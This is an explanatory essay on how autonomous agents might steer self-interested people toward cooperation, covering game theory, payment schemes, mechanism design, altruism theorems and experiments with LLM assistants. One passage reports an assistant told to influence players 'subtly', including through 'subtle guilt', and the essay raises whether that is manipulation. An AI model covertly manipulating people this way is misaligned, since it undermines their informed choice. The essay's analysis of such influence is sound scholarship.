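# Whether autonomous agents can steer self-interested people toward cooperation, and when that influence fails

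## What it means to steer self-interested people toward cooperation

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, though everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, gives climate policy as an example: each country adds only a little to the problem, so each has a reason to wait for the others to cut their emissions, and nothing improves if they all wait. Societies have long used laws, norms and reputations to deal with such problems. A newer option is an autonomous agent, a program that picks its own actions in pursuit of a goal. It can pay people, argue with them, match them with one another or take part alongside them. If its goal includes those people's payoffs, it has a reason to steer them, which means deliberately changing their choices to bring about a chosen outcome. The question is whether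 this works on people who mainly look after themselves, and when it stops working.

Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, tested whether an AI assistant could steer people toward cooperation. They recruited 1,283 people and put most of them in groups of five. In each of five rounds, every player received ten tokens, worth five cents each, and decided how many to pay into a common fund against a flood. If the fund reached six tokens per player, everyone kept the tokens they had not paid in. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost the round's earnings. In some groups, each player proposed a contribution, chatted for at least half a minute with an assistant instructed to get them to give more, then chose a final amount. The assistant ran on a large language model (an AI system that produces text). Groups without the assistant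 reached the target in 3.75 rounds on average, and groups with it in 4.29. Whether this counts as successful steering depends on factors that the success rate doesn't measure, and explaining them requires some game theory.

### The dilemmas

The simplest model of the conflict is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and defecting benefits the individual at the group's expense. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used the following payoffs, taken from an earlier experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler.

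| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 30 each | you 0, partner 37 |
| **You defect** | you 37, partner 0 | 17 each |

The four payoffs are conventionally labeled T (temptation, 37), R (reward, 30), P (punishment, 17) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). If your partner cooperates, defecting earns you 37 instead of 30. If your partner defects, defecting earns you 17 instead of 0. Defecting is better whatever your partner does, and the same is true for your partner, so you both end up with 17 when you could both have had 30. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Taking turns exploiting each other would earn each of you an average of 18.5 a round, which is still less than the 30 you would each get by cooperating.

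An agent that judged outcomes only by the pair's total payoff would count some changes as progress even though they hurt the player who cooperates. The total is 60 when both players cooperate, 34 when both defect, and 37 when only one cooperates. If one player switches from defecting to cooperating while the other keeps defecting, the total rises by 3, but the player who switched falls from 17 to 0.

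All this applies to a single round. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and a player who expects to meet the same partner again may have selfish reasons to cooperate now.

The usual model for more than two people is the public goods game, in which players may pay into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares among all of them, including those who paid nothing. The multiplier has to lie between one and the number of players, as *Measuring the Relative Utility Loss of Legitimacy Deviation* sets out. If it is below one, giving reduces the group's total. If it is above the number of players, givers get back more than they put in, so there is no dilemma. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* describes a version by Simon Gächter and colleagues with four players who hold 20 tokens each.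 Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens and the giver loses 0.6. Each player ends with 20 tokens if nobody gives and 32 if everybody gives everything. But if one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

The shared-resource problem turns the same conflict around, so that cooperating means holding back. *Preschoolers are sensitive to free riding in a public goods game* retells the classic case of a common pasture, where each herder does best in the short run with as large a herd as possible and the grass gives out. In Gächter's other version, the pot starts with 80 tokens, each of the four players may take up to 20, and every token left behind pays 0.4 to each. The arithmetic is identical: 32 each if all hold back, 20 each if all take the maximum, 44 for a lone taker. (A real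 pasture or fish stock also regrows, or fails to, which a single round leaves out.)

Self-interest conflicts less with cooperation in the flood game than in any of these. If the other four players have paid in 24 tokens between them, a fifth player who cares only about money should add six, because keeping four tokens for certain is worth more than a one-in-five chance of keeping ten. If the others have paid in almost nothing, the same player should give nothing. So, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the choice that serves a player's own interest can depend on what they expect the others to do.

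### The people

A strictly self-interested person considers only their own material payoff, and so defects in every one-round prisoner's dilemma. Many people cooperate instead. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), participants played the game once, as their only task, in one of four versions that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. The share who cooperated rose with that payoff, from 23% to 60%.

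Many of the rest are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect enough others to do so. Experimenters can tell them apart by asking each participant to fill in a schedule of how much they would give if the others gave an average of nothing, one token, two tokens and so on. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* explains that the schedule then decides the real contribution of one randomly selected group member, so answers can cost participants money. Conditional cooperators give more as the others give more, while free riders give little or nothing throughout. In the untreated group of a brain-stimulation experiment, *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, 53.6% were conditional cooperators, 21.4% were free riders and 25% were neither. *When cooperation begets cooperation* summarises work by Robert Kurzban and Daniel Houser, who sorted people differently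 and found that a quarter gave most of their money whatever the others did. The shares evidently depend on the sample and the method, so I would not rely on any one set.

The mix matters because conditional cooperators react to the others in the group. Suppose that each conditional cooperator in the four-player pot gives exactly what the other three players gave on average in the previous round. If three of them start at 20 tokens alongside one free rider, they each give 13.3 in the next round, then 8.9, then 5.9, and so on toward nothing, which is roughly how unaided groups tend to go. If somebody who gives 20 every time replaces one of the three, the remaining two settle at 10, even though the free rider still gives nothing. Real people don't match each other so exactly, but *When cooperation begets cooperation* summarises another experiment, by Weber and Murnighan, which found that steady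 givers lead others to give more, and more often.

Changing what a conditional cooperator expects of others can be enough to make him or her cooperate. It isn't enough for a strictly self-interested person in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, who earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, so the payoffs have to change. An experiment that reports only a group's average doesn't show which kind of person was influenced. Møller and colleagues did classify their players, using a test of how people divide money between themselves and others, and found that an assistant with arguments fitted to each player's type raised contributions among the "individualistic" ones. The assistant told those players that contributing insures their own earnings, which is sometimes true in the flood game, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that talk overcame selfishness.

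### The agent and its methods

A welfare-weighing agent is an artificial agent whose objective includes the payoffs of the people it deals with. Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving*, who study cars that have to merge into traffic, write the idea down for two players:

objective = (1 − *a*) × own payoff + *a* × the other's payoff

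The weight *a* runs from 0 (strict self-interest) to 1 (concern only for the other player). With several other people, the second term can be their total.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an agent whose partner cooperates scores 30 by cooperating and 37 × (1 − *a*) by defecting, so cooperating scores higher once *a* exceeds 7/37, or about 0.19. If its partner defects, the agent scores 37 × *a* by cooperating and 17 by defecting, so cooperating scores higher only when *a* exceeds 17/37, or about 0.46. In a single round, an agent with a weight below 0.19 always defects. Between 0.19 and 0.46, it cooperates if it expects its partner to, as a conditional cooperator does. Above 0.46, it always cooperates, even with someone who is exploiting it. A perfectly impartial agent, with *a* at 0.5, is in this last range.

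An agent that cares more about people does not always get more cooperation from them, so the weight *a*, which sets what the agent aims for, does not by itself determine how people respond. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) gave the language model GPT-4 a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. The fair persona cared about both sides but somewhat more about its own, and it was the only one that drew as much cooperation from people as other people did.

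Some agents, called planners, stand outside the game and have no payoff of their own to maximize. They allocate resources or recommend connections to the players. Baumann built a planner for simulated learners. It watches what they do and hands out extra rewards and penalties, aiming to maximize the sum of the players' own rewards. The extra rewards have to be funded, and Baumann also tried a revenue-neutral version.

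An agent has four methods, and payments of this kind are the only one that changes the numbers in the table. Another is to change how people see the choice, or to argue for one option. The mild form is a nudge, which presents the options differently to influence choices without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Gächter and his colleagues designed their two pots, one to fill and one to leave alone, to measure the effect of this kind of framing. The stronger form is a chatbot that answers people's objections.

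An agent can also change who deals with whom. Suppose two groups of four each have three of the exact matchers from before and one free rider, so giving decays in both. If the agent swaps the first group's free rider for a matcher from the second, the first group has four matchers, who can keep giving 20 indefinitely. The second group is left with two matchers and two free riders, and those matchers do worse than before.

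Finally, the agent can join the game as a partner and influence people through how it plays. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, people cooperated with the language model GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds when they could not talk to it, and in 84% when they could chat with it before the first round. The chat condition mixes partnership with persuasion. For larger populations, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) derive mathematically in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* that an intermediate share of agents in a social network promotes cooperation best.

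### Four tests of success

Any of these methods can succeed in one sense and fail in another, so it helps to ask whether people's choices change, whether their welfare rises, whether the change lasts once people adapt, and whether they would accept the influence if they understood it. In the flood experiment, the answer is different for nearly every question.

Players' choices changed, and a second chance to decide doesn't explain the change by itself. Players in the assistant groups had that second chance, while players in groups with no intervention did not. But players who read a fixed message between two decisions also had it, and their groups reached the target in an average of 3.76 rounds, against 3.75 with no intervention. The average was 4.29 with the assistant and 4.20 with a version that tailored its arguments.

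Welfare, measured by the average bonus, rose only from 68 cents to 72, though each player would have earned a dollar if everyone had given exactly six tokens in every round. Players without an assistant already gave 6.30 tokens on average, more than the target required, but their groups still missed it a quarter of the time because contributions were uneven. Urging everyone to give more produces some extra successes, but every token above the target is wasted, and a better adviser would have told some players to give less. Totals and averages can also hide individual losses, as when the lone cooperator's payoff drops to zero while the pair's total rises by 3.

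The assistant's effect faded after the first round, although the assistant came back in every round. When Møller and colleagues instead had it argue for giving less, groups reached the target in only 2.54 rounds, or 2.04 with tailored arguments, and this effect persisted through the game. Baumann ran a harder test of whether cooperation lasts by removing the simulated planner altogether. The learners kept cooperating in some games but needed continued intervention in others.

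Acceptance is the hardest to measure. The assistant's instructions were to influence players "subtly", and for cooperative players they included "subtle guilt about disappointing the team". A player who read those instructions afterwards might not mind, or might call them manipulation, a word whose exact definition philosophers dispute. Acceptance may also depend on how many players the agent influences. In the four-player pot game, a player who gives nothing while the other three give everything earns 44 tokens, but would earn 32 if the agent persuaded that player to give everything too. The player therefore has no selfish reason to welcome being the only one influenced. But if the likely alternative is that nobody gives and everyone ends with 20, the same player has a strong selfish reason to welcome an agent that persuades all four.

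## What theory says about paying people to cooperate

The obvious way to change the payoffs in a social dilemma is to offer people money. The amount the payer ends up spending depends on the game and is sometimes zero, because an offer can change what people do even if the payer never has to honour it.

### Promises that nobody collects

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an outside payer who can influence players only by promising them non-negative sums that depend on what everyone chooses. The payer can't change the rules, fine anyone, or ban or force a choice. The players believe the promises, and the payer can see their choices. The players need only be rational enough to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another one never does worse, whatever the other players do, and sometimes does better.

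In their example, two users each choose between a fast server and a slow one. A user alone on the fast server gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If both pick the same server, its speed halves, so they get 3 each on the fast one or 2 each on the slow one. Their combined payoff is highest, at 10, when they split up, but each would rather have the fast server. The payer promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. The table gives user 1's payoff first.

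| | User 2: fast | User 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1: fast** | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **User 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

User 1 now does better on the fast server whatever user 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2), and user 2 does better on the slow one whatever user 1 does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). So they choose different servers, neither condition for a payment is met, and the payer owes nothing.

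Smaller promises of 1 to user 1 and 4 to user 2 would have had the same effect, and they are safer if the users can make side deals. With promises of 10, the users could both pick the fast server, collect 16 in total and share it, which is more than the 10 they get by using different servers. With promises of 1 and 4, they could collect at most 8 by picking the same server.

The payer has also decided who gets the better server, and user 2 might reasonably object. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that a payer who can randomise can be fairer, still at zero cost. The payer could toss a coin to assign the servers, tell each user which one to take, and back up the advice with the same kind of promises, so that each user gets 5 on average.

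### What cooperation costs

For any single target outcome, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible bill is

price = sum over all players of (the most the player could get while the others stick to the target − what the player gets at the target)

The payer can promise as much as it needs to for other outcomes, because it pays nothing for them if they don't occur. It pays only the sums promised for the target outcome, which must make up for whatever each player could gain by leaving it. The price of an outcome is therefore zero exactly when it is an equilibrium, because that is when nobody gains by leaving.

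In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 37 − 30 = 7. The payer therefore has to pay each player 7 for mutual cooperation, or 14 a round. The payer also has to protect a player who cooperates while the other defects, since that player gets 0 but would have got 17 by defecting. The promise for this case must be slightly more than 17, because with promises of exactly 7 and 17, cooperating and defecting would pay the same whatever the other player did. Here is the game with promises of 7 and 18.

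| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 37 each | you 18, partner 37 |
| **You defect** | you 37, partner 18 | 17 each |

Cooperating now earns at least as much as defecting, and 1 more if the partner defects. If both cooperate, the payer pays 14 and does not have to pay the 18.

Paying for cooperation is a worse deal in the four-player pot than in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payer got a gain of 26 for 14. A lone free rider in the pot gains 44 − 32 = 12 tokens, so offsetting that temptation takes a payment of 12 to each player, or 48 a round. The group's earnings before the payments rise from 80 to 128, so the gain only equals the amount paid.

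In the flood game, six tokens from each of the five players is already an equilibrium, so its price is zero. A payer could promise just over six tokens to anyone who contributes exactly six when the others' total is not exactly 24. Contributing six would then be each player's best choice whatever the others did, and if everyone did so, the payer would owe nothing. Such a promise deals directly with uneven contributions, unlike general urging to give more.

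Unlike this payer, a government can tax. Suppose it took 7 from each player in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the player did, and used the money to make the payments of 7. Two cooperators would end with 30 each, and neither would gain by defecting. Mechanism design is the theory of setting rules so that self-interested choices produce a desired outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) presents it as a way to make precise the old intuition that public goods sometimes justify taxation.

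The price formula applies to a single target outcome, but a payer would often accept any of several and want the cheapest promises that lead to one of them. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, prove that finding these promises is NP-hard even with two players and a budget of zero, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The difficulty is in choosing which acceptable strategy should beat each unwanted one. Monderer and Tennenholtz had already claimed that the problem was hard, but Chen and colleagues report an error in the earlier proof. The problem stays hard even when each player has only two strategies and a payoff that depends on just three other players. In practice, a payer can pick one good outcome and pay its price, at the risk of overlooking a cheaper one.

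### People who learn as they go

People don't usually work out which strategies are dominated before they start. They try things and adjust. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes an assumption about how players learn instead of how they reason. A player's regret is how much more he or she would have earned, counting any payments, by repeating the best single choice every round against the same moves by everyone else. A no-regret player is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero. For instance, if total regret is twice the square root of the number of rounds, it is 20 after 100 rounds (0.2 a round) and 200 after 10,000 (0.02 a round).

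Many learning methods meet this condition. The comparison holds the other players' moves fixed, so it ignores the chance that a partner would have retaliated. Each round of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without payments therefore adds at least 7 to a player's regret, and a player with a regret of 200 after 10,000 rounds can have cooperated in at most 28 of them. No-regret players are a poor model of conditional cooperators, though a decent one of self-interested people who learn.

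The payer watches the game round after round. Its goal is for the players to settle on an equilibrium it has chosen, while its average payment per round falls toward zero.

No fixed total budget can guarantee this over a long enough horizon. The proof uses a game in which two players can coordinate on A or on B, and the payer wants B. The players go back to A whenever A is an equilibrium given the payments on offer. The payer can upset A by offering someone enough to leave, but each time, the players respond in a way that earns them more than half a point from the payer. With a budget of 10 points, the payer can do this at most 20 times. The players may also do as the payer likes for an early stretch, but in total they spend at most 120 rounds away from A, even if the game lasts a million. They still count as no-regret because the definition allows a number of mistakes that grows slowly with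 time. These players are a worst case, and many ordinary learners who had got used to B would stay there, since leaving would lower their payoff.

Total payments that grow more slowly than the number of rounds are enough, though. On a scale where the game's own payoffs run from 0 to 1, the payer promises each player a small bonus for making the target choice, plus 1 point of compensation whenever someone else departs from it. The target choice then beats every alternative by at least the bonus, whatever the others do, so each departure adds at least that much to a player's regret. Regret per round has to shrink, so departures and the compensation for them become rare. The remaining expense is the bonus. A larger bonus makes the players settle faster but costs more every round, so the payer has to balance the two, and the longer the game will last, the smaller the bonus can be.

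When regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, *T*, the average payment then falls in proportion to *T*^(−1/4). Cutting the average tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds, and the total paid still grows a thousandfold. For two players whose regret is exactly the square root of *T*, the theory guarantees only that the average payment to each after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.57, which is more than half of the most that anyone can earn in the game itself. Zhang, Farina and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants in this guarantee, and their simulations did better than it. In most of the games they tried, the learners reached the target exactly, with no single payment above about 8. But those learners were computer programs, and few people will play a game for 10,000 rounds.

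All of this assumes that the payer sees each player's whole strategy. That is true when everyone moves once and at the same time, because each player's move is their whole strategy. In a game with several steps, the payer may see only the moves players made, not what they would have done in other situations. Zhang, Farina and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hunting game for *n* players. In each round, either one player is picked at random to act alone or all of them act in turn. A player acting alone gets 0.5 for hunting hare and nothing for hunting stag. In the group, everyone gets 1 if all hunt stag, but as soon as one player hunts hare, the round ends and everyone gets nothing.

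Suppose everyone is hunting hare and the payer wants to persuade one player to hunt stag. It could pay that player for choosing stag when acting alone, but it would have to keep paying forever, because the player acts alone just as often after everyone has switched. Or it could pay a player who leads the group out for stag when the next player goes for hare. This costs nothing once everyone has switched, but it happens so rarely that, with *n* players, the promised payment would have to exceed *n*/2 times the game's largest payoff to outweigh the hare. With 100 players, that is more than 50 times the largest payoff. So no fixed cap on the payment per round works for all such games. If the cap can grow with the number of rounds, *T*, steering becomes possible again, but the guaranteed limit on the average payment falls only as *T*^(−1/8), so cutting it tenfold takes 100 million times as many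 rounds.

Sustaining cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is still expensive. Moving people to a better equilibrium costs little because they have no reason to leave once they arrive, but mutual cooperation in this game isn't an equilibrium, so the agent has to keep paying every round. A player who nearly always cooperated for an average payment of 5 would have earned about 2 more a round by always defecting, and so would not be a no-regret player. Each player must therefore be paid an average of at least 7 a round, which comes to about 140,000 for two players over 10,000 rounds. An agent with a limited budget should first check whether the target outcome is already an equilibrium, or whether something other than money, such as the prospect of meeting the same partner again, could make it one.

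### When the payer doesn't know the payoffs

So far the payer has known what every outcome is worth to everyone. With people it rarely does, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 drop the assumption. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, let the payer find out by paying. With one player, it keeps lowering the payment on whichever action the player has been choosing, and raising the payment on the others. On average the payments end up where the player is indifferent, and the gaps between them reveal how much more one action is worth than another. If two actions are worth 0.7 and 0.3 to the player, the average payments come out at about 0.8 and 1.2, so that both actions bring in 1.5. (It would seem simpler to raise one payment until the player switches, but a learner responds to its whole history and may switch late.)

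With several players, the payer sends each one a private signal. It pays all but one of them generously to follow their signals, studies the remaining player to learn their payoffs, and then moves on to the next. The number of rounds this takes grows with the number of possible combinations of choices, which is more than a billion for 30 people with two options each. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that no method of learning the full payoffs can avoid this growth. It is an open question whether a payer could steer people without learning all of their payoffs.

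The same paper also considers a payer with a different aim. Payments no longer have to vanish, and the payer instead maximises what it gets out of the players' behaviour minus what it spends. This seems a better description of an agent that cares about people and has a budget. If a token spent counts as much as a token earned by the players, the payer should keep paying 14 a round in the prisoner's dilemma for as long as the game lasts, since each 14 spent yields 26 for the players.

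Payments can affect what an agent learns about the other player, as well as what that player does. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) consider an agent that can't pay, doesn't know the payoffs of the other player (the learner), and can influence the learner only through its own moves. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs, and prove that any method the agent uses will fail against some no-regret learner in one of them. The agent can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates its choices, such as the update rule and step size.

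In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) study games with several steps in which the payer faces both difficulties. It doesn't know the payoffs and sees only the moves that players make. It can still learn the game and steer the players to the equilibrium it prefers, while its average payment falls toward zero at a rate of roughly *T*^(−1/8). This answers a question that Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open.

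The method of Yorulmaz and Başar, like that of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, requires players to have no regret within each signal taken separately. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that a player who gets a new signal starts learning afresh, but a person who felt cheated under one signal is unlikely to forget it when the next one arrives.

In large populations, the pattern of behaviour a payer wants may not be an equilibrium. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies games with so many players that each responds only to the overall pattern. Its payments are designed to make the target pattern stable by cancelling out the players' own rewards, though cheaper methods may exist, according to the paper.

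### Asking people what they want

A payer could also ask people about their payoffs, and sometimes it has to, because no promise based on behaviour alone will work. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which a player privately knows which of two situations holds. In the first, the payer wants the player to choose *U*, which is worth 0 to the player, over *D*, which is worth 7. In the second, the payer wants the player to choose *D*, worth 4, over *U*, worth 5. The payer sees the choice but not the situation, so it has to make the same promises in both. It would have to promise at least 7 more for *U* than for *D* and also at least 1 more for *D* than for *U*, which is impossible whatever its budget.

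People may lie when asked how much they value something, but the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism removes their reason to. Suppose three neighbours are considering a flood barrier that costs 90, split equally. It is worth 60 to Ana, 25 to Ben and 20 to Cal. After paying 30 each, Ana gains 30, Ben loses 5 and Cal loses 10, so the group gains 15 and the barrier is worth building. Under the mechanism, each neighbour reports a gain or loss, and they build the barrier if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changes the decision also pays what the change costs the others.

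If everyone is honest, Ana's report changes the decision, because Ben's and Cal's reports alone total −15. She pays 15 on top of her share and still comes out 15 ahead. Understating her gain wouldn't reduce the charge, which depends only on what the others report. If she understates it by too much, she loses the barrier. To stop the project, Ben would have to claim a loss of more than 20. He would then owe the 20 that Ana and Cal jointly lose, which is more than the 5 he loses by telling the truth.

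Getting honest reports this way has drawbacks, however. Ben and Cal end up worse off than they would without the barrier, so they wouldn't sign up voluntarily. Ana's 15 also has to leave the group. If the neighbours agreed to give it to Ben and Cal, Cal could exaggerate his loss a little to raise Ana's charge and his own share of it. The mechanism may also require a great deal of information. In the auctions that Monderer and Tennenholtz discuss, a bidder has to put a value on every possible bundle of goods, and 20 goods make more than a million bundles.

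Two well-known theorems show that better rules can't remove all of these problems. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately studied rules under which people report only rankings and no money is involved. They proved that if at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, every rule that picks a single winner without using chance either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards lying. Suppose nine people choose a plan by simple vote. Four prefer *A*, three prefer *B*, and two prefer *C* but would take *B* over *A*. If everyone votes honestly, *A* wins. If the two supporters of *C* vote for *B* instead, *B* wins by five to four, which they prefer. The theorem doesn't apply to the neighbours' mechanism because that mechanism uses money and assumes each neighbour can put a price on the barrier.

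Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that payments have limits when a seller and a buyer each privately value the same item and neither is sure that a trade is worthwhile. No rule can make every worthwhile trade happen, give both sides reason to be honest, leave both willing to take part, and do without an outside subsidy. If the item is worth 40 to the seller and 70 to the buyer, the usual Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments charge the buyer 40 and give the seller 70, so someone else must supply the other 30. An agent that brokers voluntary deals between self-interested people under these conditions must therefore either subsidise them or let some good deals fall through.

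### When nobody can see who slacked

The payers so far could see who had done what, but in a team they often see only the joint result. Suppose two workers each decide whether to put in a full day, which adds 80 to the team's output and requires effort that 48 in pay would just compensate. Both should work, because each adds more than 48. If one idles, output drops from 160 to 80, and since nobody can tell which one idled, the pay rule has to deter both. Each worker's pay must therefore fall by at least 48 when output drops, or 96 in total. But if the rule always distributes exactly what the team produces, total pay falls by only 80, so no such rule can keep both working.

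Holmstrom made the general argument in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), and Border fills in the proof in *Moral hazard in teams* (2004). Workers can vary their effort smoothly, and at the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs each worker exactly what it adds to output. To make that last bit worthwhile, each worker would have to receive everything it adds, but the workers share the output, so they can't all receive the full amount.

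The remedy is to stop paying the workers everything the team produces. If each worker receives 70 when output reaches 160 and nothing when it falls short, neither gains by being the only one to idle. Holmstrom saw a role here for an outsider who runs the scheme and keeps whatever the workers don't receive. An artificial agent could do this in principle, but cooperation would be only one of the possible equilibria. If each worker expects the other to idle, both will, because one worker's full day can't reach the target. The workers must also believe that the agent will withhold their pay. If one idles and the team produces 80, an agent that cares about the workers will be tempted to give them the money anyway, and workers who expect that have less reason to work.

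Measuring more of what a team produces can also help. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a scheme that pays out everything the team produces can usually sustain efficient work if output has enough separate dimensions. For four people who each supply one kind of effort, two measures are usually enough.

### Where the assumptions fail

The cheapest results depend on promising payments that the payer expects never to have to make, and the promises work only if people believe them. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who sees an even chance of being paid will value the promise of 18 at 9. That is less than the 17 from defecting, so they will defect if they expect their partner to. The payer also needs reserves, and should be able to pay 18,000 if it makes the promise to 1,000 pairs at once.

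Side deals are harder to rule out. In the prisoner's dilemma, promising a lone cooperator more than 37 encourages them. One player can cooperate while the other defects, and the two can then share more than the 74 they would get by both cooperating. Side deals defeat the neighbours' mechanism more easily. If Ben and Cal each claim a loss of 40, the proposed barrier is rejected, and neither pays a charge because either claim alone would have blocked it. Together they save 15, and Ana goes without a barrier that the group as a whole would have wanted.

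The payer can also be wrong about what people care about. Suppose it offers 6 because it believes a player gains 6 by defecting, but the real gain is 7. A strictly self-interested player who expects the partner to cooperate will still defect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues add a margin to every payment to cover the error in their estimates. But a margin doesn't stop the payer from paying people who would have cooperated anyway. A conditional cooperator with a reliable partner receives 7 a round for doing what they would have done unpaid, and in some settings the payment may crowd out their own motive to cooperate.

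## What theory says about generosity, reciprocity and commitment

An agent can still be generous when people doubt its promises of payment, and it can make that generosity unconditional or dependent on what others do. The economist Gary Becker described one special case, a family, in which unconditional generosity is enough to bring about cooperation.

### Giving last

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, imagined a household head who cares about everyone in the family and gives money to all of them. He argued that even a selfish child would then try to maximise the family's total income, and called this the "rotten kid" theorem. If a child gives up $5 to raise a sibling's income by $8, the family has $3 more to share. The head wants everyone to benefit when the family gets richer, and so gives the child more than $5 in return. A selfish child who foresees this will help the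 sibling.

The same reasoning can solve the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Suppose a benefactor with 120 to spare watches two selfish people play. Afterwards it gives each player enough to end up with a quarter of all the money, and it keeps the remaining half.

| | Before the gifts | All the money | After the gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 30 each | 180 | 45 each |
| **One defects** | 37 and 0 | 157 | 39.25 each |
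| **Both defect** | 17 each | 154 | 38.5 each |

Cooperating now earns a player more whatever the other player does (45 rather than 39.25 if the other cooperates, and 39.25 rather than 38.5 if the other defects). The benefactor gives away 30 when both cooperate, about twice the 14 that a payer needs to get the same outcome with promises. But nobody has to trust the benefactor to keep its word, because it wants to make these gifts anyway.

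The theorem requires the benefactor to be rich enough to give something to everyone. If it had 60 instead of 120, it would want a lone defector to end with about 24, but the defector already has 37 and the benefactor can't take any of it away. Two cooperators would get no gifts and keep their 30 each, so either one would again gain by defecting.

The benefactor also has to give last. If it hands out the money before the game, the players have no further gifts to hope for, so they defect. Becker didn't discuss the order of moves. According to *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007), Jack Hirshleifer was the first to point out that it matters, citing King Lear, who gives his daughters everything while he still needs their goodwill.

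Even a rich benefactor who gives last can fail. In *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989), Theodore Bergstrom worked out what the theorem needs. Each child's welfare must have the form

welfare = *A* × money + *B*

where *A* is the same for every child, though *B* can differ, and both can depend on what the children do. An extra dollar must therefore be worth as much to one child as to another, and no child may be able to change that. A child who enjoys spending more when there is time to spare breaks the rule. By taking too much time off, the child reduces the family's income but becomes a cheaper person to make happy, and a parent who wants happy children may respond by giving that child more. Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, lists other failures, for instance when people choose between spending now and later, or decide whether to move house. He concludes that the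 theorem breaks down in models that make "slight concessions toward realism".

### When help replaces effort

People can also make a dollar worth more to them by staying poor. The economist James Buchanan analysed this problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, which the *Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces Buchanan's payoffs, which run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the giver's payoff listed first.

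| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| **Giver helps** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Giver refuses** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The giver prefers to help no matter what the recipient does. The recipient can see this and works less, which leaves the giver with a payoff of 3 instead of 4. A threat to refuse help would get the recipient working, but carrying it out would leave the giver with 2 at best.

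In Buchanan's other version, the giver wants to help only if the recipient doesn't work. Suppose an agent tops up anyone who has less than 50 to that amount. A person can earn 20 by working, but the effort feels like losing 12. The agent gives them 30 if they work and 50 if they don't. They end up with 50 either way, so they don't work, and the agent spends an extra 20 to spare them an effort worth 12. The agent does better by giving 30 in advance and nothing more. The person then has the equivalent of 38 if they work and 30 if they don't.

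So this agent should give first, while Becker's household head should give last. Dijkstra derives the conditions that separate the two cases. Giving first gets altruists the outcome they like best if and only if each selfish person's actions, on balance, don't affect anyone else's payoff. Giving last does so if and only if selfish people can't change how much it costs the altruist to make them better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, each choice affects the other player, so the agent has to see the choices before giving. In the top-up case, the worker's effort affects only the worker, but the worker can attract more help by earning less.

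Giving first works only if the agent then stops giving. If the person idles anyway and turns up with 30, an agent that wants everyone to have 50 will want to add another 20, and a person who expects the extra 20 will idle. The usual remedies, as Sescon describes them, are to announce rules in advance that make help conditional and to hand the decision to someone instructed to follow them. A program could be a good delegate, since its owner can fix the rules and leave it no discretion. Simply making the agent care more would not help. In *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, which formalizes Buchanan's game, more altruistic givers are less likely to have the courage to withhold help.

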